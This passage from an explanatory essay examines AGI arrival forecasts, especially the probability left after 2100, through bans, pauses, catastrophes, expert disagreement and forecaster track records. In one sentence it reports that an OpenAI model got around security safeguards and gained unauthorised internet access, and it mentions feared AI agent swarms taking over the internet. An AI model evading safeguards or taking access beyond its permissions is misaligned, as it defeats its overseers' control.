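| Chance of a halt starting in 2027 | Length needed to move the 90% date past 2100 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18 years |
| 50% | 28 years |
| 20% | 45 years |
| 10% | 60 years |
| 5% | even a permanent halt isn't enough |

Research might not resume exactly where it left off. If companies went on making better chips during a ban on AI, researchers could catch up quickly once it ended. A war that destroyed the chip factories would make catching up slower.

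### Catastrophe

Human extinction before AGI would mean it is never built, but most catastrophes would leave survivors who could rebuild and resume the work. The Second World War destroyed much of West Germany's and Japan's industry, but by the mid-1950s both countries were producing more than before the war.

AI depends so heavily on TSMC's factories that a war over Taiwan could set it back by years. But the chip designs and research papers would survive, and several rich countries would have strong reasons to rebuild the factories. To delay AGI past 2100, a catastrophe would probably have to wreck industrial civilisation and prevent it from recovering for most of the century. That is much less likely than a disaster that slows AI down for a decade.

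A catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with help from weaker AI, can be a reason to answer "never" only if it comes before AGI. A catastrophe caused by AGI doesn't count, even if it kills everyone, because AGI would already have arrived.

Forecasters on websites that score predictions also have little incentive to include extinction, since nobody would be left to mark them wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

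In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company called the pause a "real competitive cost".

Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones. Its smaller-scale research continues in the meantime (Exame, *Dona do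 Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA*, 2026).

These measures hardly change a forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each one buys:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
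| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require | about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all of them are very uncertain. But even the longest delay in the table would only move a 90% date from mid-2083 to the end of that year.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He isn't asking for a ban, and he wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

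So the pauses are weak evidence for a 70-year halt. They show that AI companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but Anthropic delayed its training run to finish specific tasks, such as protecting the new model from theft, and it plans to resume. Such pauses could even make a ban less likely if they prevent an accident that would make governments want one.

A better argument for taking a long halt seriously is that a halt meant to be temporary could last past 2100. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while the US tries very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would keep the most dangerous systems from being built until people know with high confidence how to make them safe. He expects this to take many years but sets no deadline, so the halt could continue indefinitely if nobody ever met that condition.

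An accident could also change the politics much faster than the pauses have. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Whether governments would agree to stop

A lasting ban would need both the United States and China to take part. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

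ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. It concludes that the US could slow down without losing its lead, because China would have less to copy. This is a good argument for an American slowdown, but a 14-month gap is far too short for an American ban to delay AGI until 2100, since China would still be working on it.

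The US government doesn't want a ban. In November, President Trump said the country opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same article quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party had just won the midterm elections by a wide margin. *人类可能控制不住AI了，两大巨头接连发出警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, argues that the Democrats' win and growing public worry have made an AI safety law more likely. Amodei wants such a law to let the government stop the development of models too powerful to control. A government could use that power for decades without banning AGI.

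The US and China have taken small steps towards cooperating on AI. In September they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover preventing misunderstandings, testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this.

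None of this limits what either country may build, and the US and China have only agreed to talk. Optimists about treaties could point to 1963, when the US and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August, but those two countries had already been negotiating about tests for years.

### How long bans have lasted

Some bans on technology have lasted for decades. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China didn't sign it and went on testing in the atmosphere, but nobody has done so since 1980. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. The US banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered the ban's repeal until 2025.

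Other bans have been less successful. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war, but Italy, Iraq and Syria all used them after joining it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, but by early 1975 they had agreed on rules for resuming them.

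The successful bans mostly covered things that people could do without. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could still test them underground, and few people want to be cloned. AGI would be worth trillions of dollars a year and might give a country a decisive military advantage, so the temptation to cheat on a ban would be much greater.

A ban on AGI also has to work every time, because one successful violation means that AGI has arrived. The ban on chemical weapons is still worth having after several violations. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although most of his field thought nobody should try it yet. He went to prison only after the twins were born.

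The best reason to think a ban on AGI could hold is that training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, which come from a few factories that inspectors could watch much more easily than a biology lab. This advantage would shrink as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed. Even if a ban slowed that improvement from threefold a year to 10% a year, the same result would take almost 800 times less computing power after 70 years.

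A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance of a worldwide ban and the chance that it survives. If a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 10% chance of lasting 74 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, the ban has a 48% chance of lasting that long. Someone who thinks a strict worldwide ban is 20% likely to start soon should add about 2 percentage points for a ban that lasts past 2100 if the yearly chance of collapse is 3%, and almost 10 if it is 1%.

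The events of 2026 are some reason to raise the 20%. They are almost no evidence on whether the yearly chance of collapse would be 3% or 1%, which matters just as much. The historical examples make 1% look optimistic for something this valuable, so a few percentage points seems more reasonable than ten.

### Deciding not to build or use AGI

Even without a ban, people could hold back from developing AGI. In the LessWrong thread, Ben Pace at first gave a 30% probability to a stable state of this kind.

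OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's announcement, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and it thinks every leading AI company should be willing to say the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to relax the limits as safety measures improve.

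Such limits wouldn't stop AGI even if every company kept to them forever, because they would allow an AI that only matches skilled humans. A forecaster could cite them to justify answering "never" to a question about AI vastly smarter than people, but would need a different reason to give the same answer for AGI.

A refusal to *use* AGI affects only some forecasts. AI Impacts asked only about feasibility, so an employer's preference for human staff shouldn't change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires commercial availability, so it would never be reached if every company that built AGI kept it for its own use. To prevent the milestone until 2101, every such company would have to keep forgoing the revenue from selling AGI, even as more companies became able to build it.

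It is easier to imagine people keeping some jobs for humans. They might never accept a machine as a juror or a priest, however capable it was. Someone who believes this can expect AGI by 2030 and still answer "never" when asked when machines will have replaced every worker.

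## Allowing for wrong models and for disagreement among experts

Chip shortages, missing ideas, wars and treaties are specific reasons why AGI might come late. A forecaster may also be wrong for a reason nobody has thought of. This possibility alone can put the 90% date after 2100, even for someone whose own model predicts AGI in the 2030s.

### Mixing two views

Suppose a forecaster has a model that leaves a 2% chance of AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and she gives it 80% weight. The other 20% goes to people who think her whole approach is mistaken and who put that chance at 50%. Her overall chance is

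0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 50% = 1.6% + 10% = 11.6%

Her 90% date is therefore after 2100, and 10 of the 11.6 percentage points after 2100 come from views that she thinks are probably wrong. Even if a better version of her model put no probability after 2100, the total would only fall to 10%. Halving the weight she gives the sceptics would lower it to 6.8%. If her other numbers stay the same, the 90% date passes 2100 once the sceptics' weight exceeds one sixth.

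Mixing in the sceptics' view moves the median much less than the 90th percentile. If the forecaster's model is a lognormal curve with a median at the end of 2035, and the sceptics expect the same small chance of AGI every year, mixing the two moves the median to the second half of 2038 and the 90th percentile from 2060 to 2113.

### Why doubt adds more late dates than early ones

If a model is wrong, AGI could arrive much later than the model's date, but no earlier than today. If the model predicts a ten-year wait and could be off by a factor of two, the true wait is between five and 20 years, so AGI could arrive up to five years earlier than predicted or up to ten years later. If the model could be off by a factor of ten, AGI could arrive up to nine years earlier or up to 90 years later.

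A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make its forecasts less uncertain. One of the forecasters replied in the comments that it should on average, but that they might become less confident if AGI came to look further away. They would then spread the probability over more years, partly because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on.

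A model's forecasts also deserve less trust the further ahead they go. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far, and it wouldn't confidently extend METR's time-horizon trend for 30 years. METR's data start in 2019, so by this rule, at the end of 2025 the trend could be expected to last until about 2032. The project still runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, and the 90th percentile comes from those late runs.

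### Three adjustments made by hand

In December 2025, Lifland's version of the AI Futures Project's model put the median arrival date for an Automated Coder in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062. He moved them to mid-2032 and 2085. According to the project, he chose a later median mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because AI companies might run short of good training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

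Lifland lengthened the wait until the median date by about a third and the wait until the 90th-percentile date by about 60%. If he had lengthened both by a third, his 90th-percentile date would have been about 2074. His actual date is a decade or so later because he added extra uncertainty about the late part of the forecast.

Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his forecast at both ends. He still felt that an Automated Coder was at most five years away, but he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend. If time horizons grew at a constant rate instead of accelerating, his model's date moved five years later, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent AI models brought it back to 2030. He settled on a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

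That 6% is too small to put the 90% date after 2050, let alone after 2100. It need not conflict with the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses, which leaves at least 10% after 2050, because the two forecasts use different definitions. Kokotajlo's is for AI that equals top experts at virtually every cognitive task, while the project uses "AGI" more loosely.

Brendan Halstead published his first forecast with the AI Futures Project in August 2026, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. His model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. The project reports that he thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. He listed reasons to expect earlier dates, such as the model's outdated figures for AI spending, and reasons to expect later ones, such as the possibility that AI systems' poor judgement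 becomes the main obstacle.

Taking ten points off each figure nearly doubles the probability left after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. It also lowers the yearly chance of AGI arriving between the two dates from about 20% to 13%. If the yearly chance stayed at 13%, Halstead's 90% date would be around the start of 2040. That date would fall after 2100 only if half of the remaining 20 points were after 2100.

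All three men allowed that the model might be flawed, but they still gave most of the weight to its general approach. This allows for less doubt than giving 20% of the weight to people who reject the approach altogether, and it has less effect on the probability that AGI arrives after 2100.

### A model that deserved distrust

Lifland had good reason to be careful, because critics had found serious mistakes in his previous timelines model, the one behind *AI 2027*. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of it.

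One of titotal's objections was that the model gave too much weight to the assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. The forecast also depends strangely little on how capable a superhuman coder has to be. Raising the required time horizon from 10 to 1,200 working years adds only about four months, compared with 31 months if the doubling time is constant.

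titotal also showed that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. Much of this came from a bug in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. The project also made corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, these changes moved the time-horizon model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

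The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each but rejected most of titotal's other criticisms. It now thinks faster-than-exponential growth deserves more weight than the 45% it originally gave. It argues, for example, that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

Before anyone found these mistakes, Lifland had set his own median at 2030, later than either of his models' medians. The corrected median of November 2029 is close to that, and he has said he is glad he made the adjustment. This is some evidence that his instinct was good, but not strong evidence, because nobody has built a superhuman coder and he can only compare one forecast with another.

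Mistakes in a model can make its dates too late as well as too early. Better growth figures, for example, moved the date from Davidson's 2023 model earlier. Learning that a model is unreliable is therefore a reason to widen the forecast in both directions. Moving the median later requires some reason to think that most of the undiscovered mistakes make the date too early.

A simple model can easily leave out a step that takes time. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development didn't allow for the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms. The AI Futures Project suspects there are similar omissions it hasn't noticed.

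titotal drew a broader conclusion, that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed about the plans but pointed out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean very different things. It could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which would put 93% of the probability after 2100. It could also mean giving some weight to the heads of AI companies, who mostly expect AGI soon.

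Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, since ignoring it amounts to assuming that it is far off. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, similarly praises the technical criticism but finds titotal much too confident about the philosophical conclusions. A forecaster who rejects a bad model still has to decide how much probability to put after 2100.

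### Ord's case for a broad forecast

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that expert disagreement justifies a long tail, an argument that doesn't require finding a fault in any particular model. One of his premises is that well-informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range. An equally well-informed rival judges better about half the time, and the experts come from different fields, so nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence.

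The second premise is that many experts' own forecasts are broad. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks a forecaster "could do a lot worse" than to combine the three.

He concludes that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution. In his later interview with Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 but said he couldn't rule out AGI arriving within nine months.

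This is a convincing argument against a narrow range, but it doesn't establish how late the 90% date should be. Ord's own 90% date is in the 2120s, probably later than he would get by combining the three experts' forecasts. Erdil had the latest dates of the three, and his 2025 forecast leaves only about an 8% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 if his yearly chance stays constant. Averaging his forecast with the other two would leave a smaller chance.

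A later 90% date requires counting more people as experts or allowing for all three being wrong. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AGI would not be recognised before 2100, though under a demanding definition. A combined forecast's 90% date can therefore fall before or after 2100 depending on whose forecasts it includes.

Ord stresses that a broad forecast doesn't allow people to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though the experts think it probably won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away won't help either, because it will probably last until AGI is almost here.

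### Whether to plan mostly for early arrival

Ord thinks people trying to make AI go well put too little effort into projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. AI governance, for example, was an obscure idea when he first heard of it about ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work on it. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

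In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, accepted that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

His other reasons are about how much the work achieves. Few people are working on the problem now, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more to gain from preparing for it. He expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

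The disagreement is partly about probabilities. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and Greenblatt gives 50%. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. Under Ord's forecast, the first project is equally worthwhile only if it does four times as much good when it helps as the second does when it helps. Under Greenblatt's, it only has to do the same amount. Their milestones differ, though, so the real gap between their forecasts may be smaller.

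Greenblatt may be too optimistic about how well work aimed at early arrival carries over to later arrival. Ord warns that if AI safety researchers talk mainly about near dates and those dates pass without AGI, people may dismiss them just when their advice is needed. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small, and neither has measured the effect.

The probability after 2100 hardly matters to this dispute. Moving ten percentage points from the 2060s to after 2100 would not change the chance of arrival within five years, and a ten-year project would finish in time either way.

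### Experts who copy one another

Ord's argument treats experts as separate sources of evidence, but they read and defer to each other. For his August 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo had to estimate how quickly AI's boost to coding speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. According to the AI Futures Project, he chose a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

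A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update first placed his timelines between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he decided he was pretty close to Lifland on two milestones, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

When forecasters copy each other, their average can put too little probability after 2100. Suppose nine forecasters each put 3% after 2100 and a tenth puts 50%, for an average of 7.7%. If the nine got their views from only three independent sources, and each source counts once, the average rises to almost 15%. If the sceptics are the ones copying each other, the simple average puts too much probability after 2100. Copying is therefore a good reason not to count every forecaster equally, but it doesn't support a narrow forecast.

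One person's models can also be too similar. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive gave almost the same date. He took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But all three were parts of the same larger model, and he had guessed the inputs to each. The project says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admits they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

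### Experts who have thought little about the question

The AI Futures Project says that most experts don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI, and cites the large effect of question wording in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. That is a fair reason to give the survey less weight, including its very late dates, because someone can know a lot about training neural networks without having considered what the world will be like in 2100.

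Listening only to people who have studied AGI timelines may produce dates that are too early on average, since many of them probably chose the subject because they already thought AGI might come soon. Ord's first premise doesn't depend on the survey, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil have all thought hard about the question and still disagree.

### Doubt added by feel

A forecaster can give "unknown mistakes" as a reason every year, whatever has happened. In August 2026, Lifland gave the same two reasons for a later median as he had in December 2025, in nearly the same words. In December, he said his new model needed less adjustment than the old one because he and his colleagues had tested it better. He still made its median later by about a year and a half, roughly the same adjustment he had made to the old model's median.

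The forecasters do revise their medians in response to evidence, however. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote down what would change his mind. For example, he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled. By April 2026, he and Lifland had both moved their medians for an Automated Coder earlier by more than a year, according to the AI Futures Project.

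The late percentiles are harder to correct, because nothing that happened in 2026 could show whether 2062 or 2085 was the better 90% date. A forecaster can still say what the extra doubt is about and what would reduce it. Lifland should worry less about data if companies train much better systems on AI-generated data, and less about unknown mistakes if critics go through the model carefully and find little wrong.

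Keeping track of the doubts a forecast already includes also helps to avoid counting them twice. The forecaster who gave 20% weight to sceptics did so because her model might be wrong. If she then adds five percentage points to the probability of AGI after 2100 for unknown errors in the model, she is probably counting some of that doubt again.

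## How the share beyond 2100 has changed and whether it can be tested

Forecasters' median dates for AGI have become much earlier in a few years. The Metaculus median was around 2070 in 2020, and 80,000 Hours reports that it was 2033 by February 2026. The probability forecasters give to "after 2100 or never" seems to have changed much less, though few groups have published it more than once.

### Published figures for 2100

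In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on their answers from June to October. Samotsvety (2022) published its forecasts that September and new ones four months later. The table compares these with AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the 2026 answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose question depends on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists.

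| Date | Group | Arrival by 2100 | Milestone | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Samotsvety | 73% (members: 45% to 80%) | AI that changes the economy as much as cheap replacements for human labour would | none |
| September 2022 | Samotsvety | 81% (members: 45% to 99.5%) | transformative AI | no catastrophe first |
| October 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 74.8% | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | none |
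| October 2022 | Tournament experts | 85% | same | none |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | 81% (members: 67% to 93%) | AI that passes a very hard Turing test | none |
| January 2023 | Curve fitted to the row above | 89% | same | AGI arrives eventually |
| 2023 | AI researchers | just under 80% | high-level machine intelligence | no major disruption to science |
| April to May 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | none |
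| April to May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 80% | same | none |

There is no clear trend. Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' figure rose from 74.8% to 80% and the experts' fell from 85% to 80%, but the groups had different members in each year and forecast different events. The 85% is also the median of at most 15 experts, only five of whom specialised in AI.

The 2022 superforecasters' answers varied by much more than five points. Their tournament answers were 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, which would put 2070 at about 42% if the probability rises in a straight line. Just after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median chance of 13% for AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally large change.

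*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also points out inconsistencies in the later survey's forecasts. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, but the figure for 2100 should be at least as high because it also covers the years up to 2070.

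Samotsvety's two forecasts came from nearly the same people, so the rise from 73% to 81% looks more like a real change of mind. Samotsvety attributed it to more time to think, trying out new AI systems, and relying less on Laplace's rule and similar arguments. But the group had also switched to a milestone that may be easier to reach and a different way of averaging. Three of the eight members went above 80% in January, whereas none had in September.

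The 89% comes from a reader who fitted a gamma curve to each member's January forecast and combined the curves, so it isn't anyone's own opinion. This method moved the group's 90% date from 2164 to 2104. Two members had written "N/A" for the 90% date because they thought other catastrophes left AGI only an 80% to 90% chance of ever arriving, but a gamma curve approaches 100% regardless.

The original 90% date of 2164 is the average of the other six members' dates, so it also leaves out these two. If their "N/A" answers count as later than any year, the middle of the eight answers falls between 2200 and 2250. One of the two had no 90% date despite having the earliest median in the group, 2034.

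### Two people's forecasts over time

Following one forecaster at a time avoids the problem of changing groups. The AI Futures Project has compiled a history of the median forecasts for AGI's arrival made by Kokotajlo and by Lifland, who was also a leading member of Samotsvety.

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
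| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The 2018 figure is a reconstruction. Kokotajlo had given human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and the project guesses that this meant a median of about 2070.

In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance by 2100, partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. The next year he found he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two benchmarks and moved his median ten years earlier, but noted that his forecast still had "a fat right tail". By September 2022 he put 20% of his probability after 2100, assuming no catastrophe came first, down from about a third in 2021.

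His current probability of AGI arriving after 2100 has to be inferred from his forecasts for other milestones. In December 2025, his 90% date for an Automated Coder, which should come before AGI, was 2085. His 90% date for superintelligence, which should come after AGI, was 2165. So he probably puts around 10% on AGI arriving after 2100.

Lifland's median was 39 years away in 2021 and nine years away in January 2026. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, the 2021 median would have left about a quarter of the probability after 2100, close to the third he actually gave. The 2026 median would leave about 0.3%. The probability he puts after 2100 has fallen, but by much less than it would have under this assumption.

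Kokotajlo's share beyond 2100 has shrunk more. In August 2020 he put 15% after 2100, with a median in the mid-2030s. By December 2025 he gave a 6% chance that there would be no AGI by 2050, which implies at most 6% after 2100. For superintelligence, however, he gives a 90% chance that it arrives by 2195, which leaves more than 10% after 2100.

### Scoring the same people on nearer dates

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the people who make such forecasts also make shorter-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's results on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given the actual outcome.

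| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about the climate, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

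The superforecasters' forecasts of training costs were even less accurate. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and that a company had already spent more than that by 2023. In their forecasts, this cost doubles only every 8.4 years and reaches about $300 million in 2050. In the years before the tournament, it had doubled about every six months. At that pace, the growth they forecast over 26 years would take about a year and a half.

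Experts may still be underestimating AI progress. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert expected the longest time horizon on METR's tests, at 80% reliability, to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts gave the horizon a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, but at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would reach that length about six months after the May figure.

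People who expect AGI early have done better in at least one test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, but one year of accurate benchmark forecasts is weak evidence that their AGI forecasts are accurate too.

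### Whether these errors discredit a long tail

A sceptic's late dates may come from the same judgement that got the benchmarks and training costs wrong. In Cotra's biological anchors model, slow growth in training spending was the biggest reason the superforecasters' inputs gave later dates than hers. Hadshar found that their most conservative inputs gave a 31% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2100, compared with 71% for their most aggressive inputs and 78% for Cotra's. A wrong forecast of spending can therefore put a large share of the probability after 2100 by itself.

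The forecaster from the previous section shows how much such errors could matter. She gave 80% weight to her own model, which put a 2% chance on AGI arriving after 2100, and 20% to sceptics who put the chance at 50%, so her combined forecast was 11.6%. Suppose her model had given the actual benchmark results a 25% chance and the sceptics had given them 10%, roughly the averages in the table. If she counts the four results as one piece of evidence, because they measure similar abilities, she should cut the sceptics' weight from 20% to about 9%. Her share after 2100 then drops to 6.4%, and her 90% date moves from after 2100 to before it.

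The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI benchmarks than about whether AGI would arrive after 2100. The experts gave the actual benchmark results two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they still put 13% of their probability for AGI after 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 25%.

LEAP's superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. They expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts, and an eight-hour time horizon by 2028 rather than 2030. Yet they still put 20% of their probability after 2100. Evidently, people can expect fast progress in the next few years and also give substantial probability to AGI arriving much later.

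The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. It did not compare accuracy with forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

The errors are good evidence against a tail that depends on slow growth in computing power or spending, but much weaker evidence against one that depends on a missing idea, a ban or a catastrophe, since an AI's exam results have little to do with these.

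### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to take a question seriously even if nobody will know the answer for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting skilled forecasters into two teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other team to try hard to find the truth should do the same.

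They illustrate this with a question about how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie can each answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could all win by answering 0. But if Anna always does the careful modelling and the others know it, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to win.

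The method can fail if forecasters don't make an effort or if friends on opposite teams agree on their answers. People might also ignore a fact they think the other team has missed. Large teams help with this last problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

For AGI, the more serious problem is a bias that forecasters expect each other to have. Someone who privately puts a 40% chance on AGI arriving after 2100, but expects the other team to answer 20%, scores best by answering 20%. Karger and colleagues rely on the forecasters' good track records to prevent this. But the superforecasters had good track records too, mostly on politics and economics, and still got training costs badly wrong.

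Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten things less than a month ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes by trying to match the real outcomes, a second competed by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's.

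The participants also gave 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the second group did slightly worse than the first when these were scored too. But the score added up the squared distances from all five percentiles to the real outcome, so the best strategy was to enter the same number five times. The experiment therefore can't show whether reciprocal scoring produces honest late percentiles.

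The tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Forecasters gave their own answers and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar reports that superforecasters got higher scores than experts and tended to be more sceptical of fast progress.

The superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, but no better at predicting the experts. Their high scores may therefore show only that they know how other superforecasters think, which would not be a reason to trust the sceptics. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. During the tournament, the standard deviation of their answers to the question about Bostrom fell by 42%, while that of the five AI experts roughly tripled.

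### What waiting does to the tail

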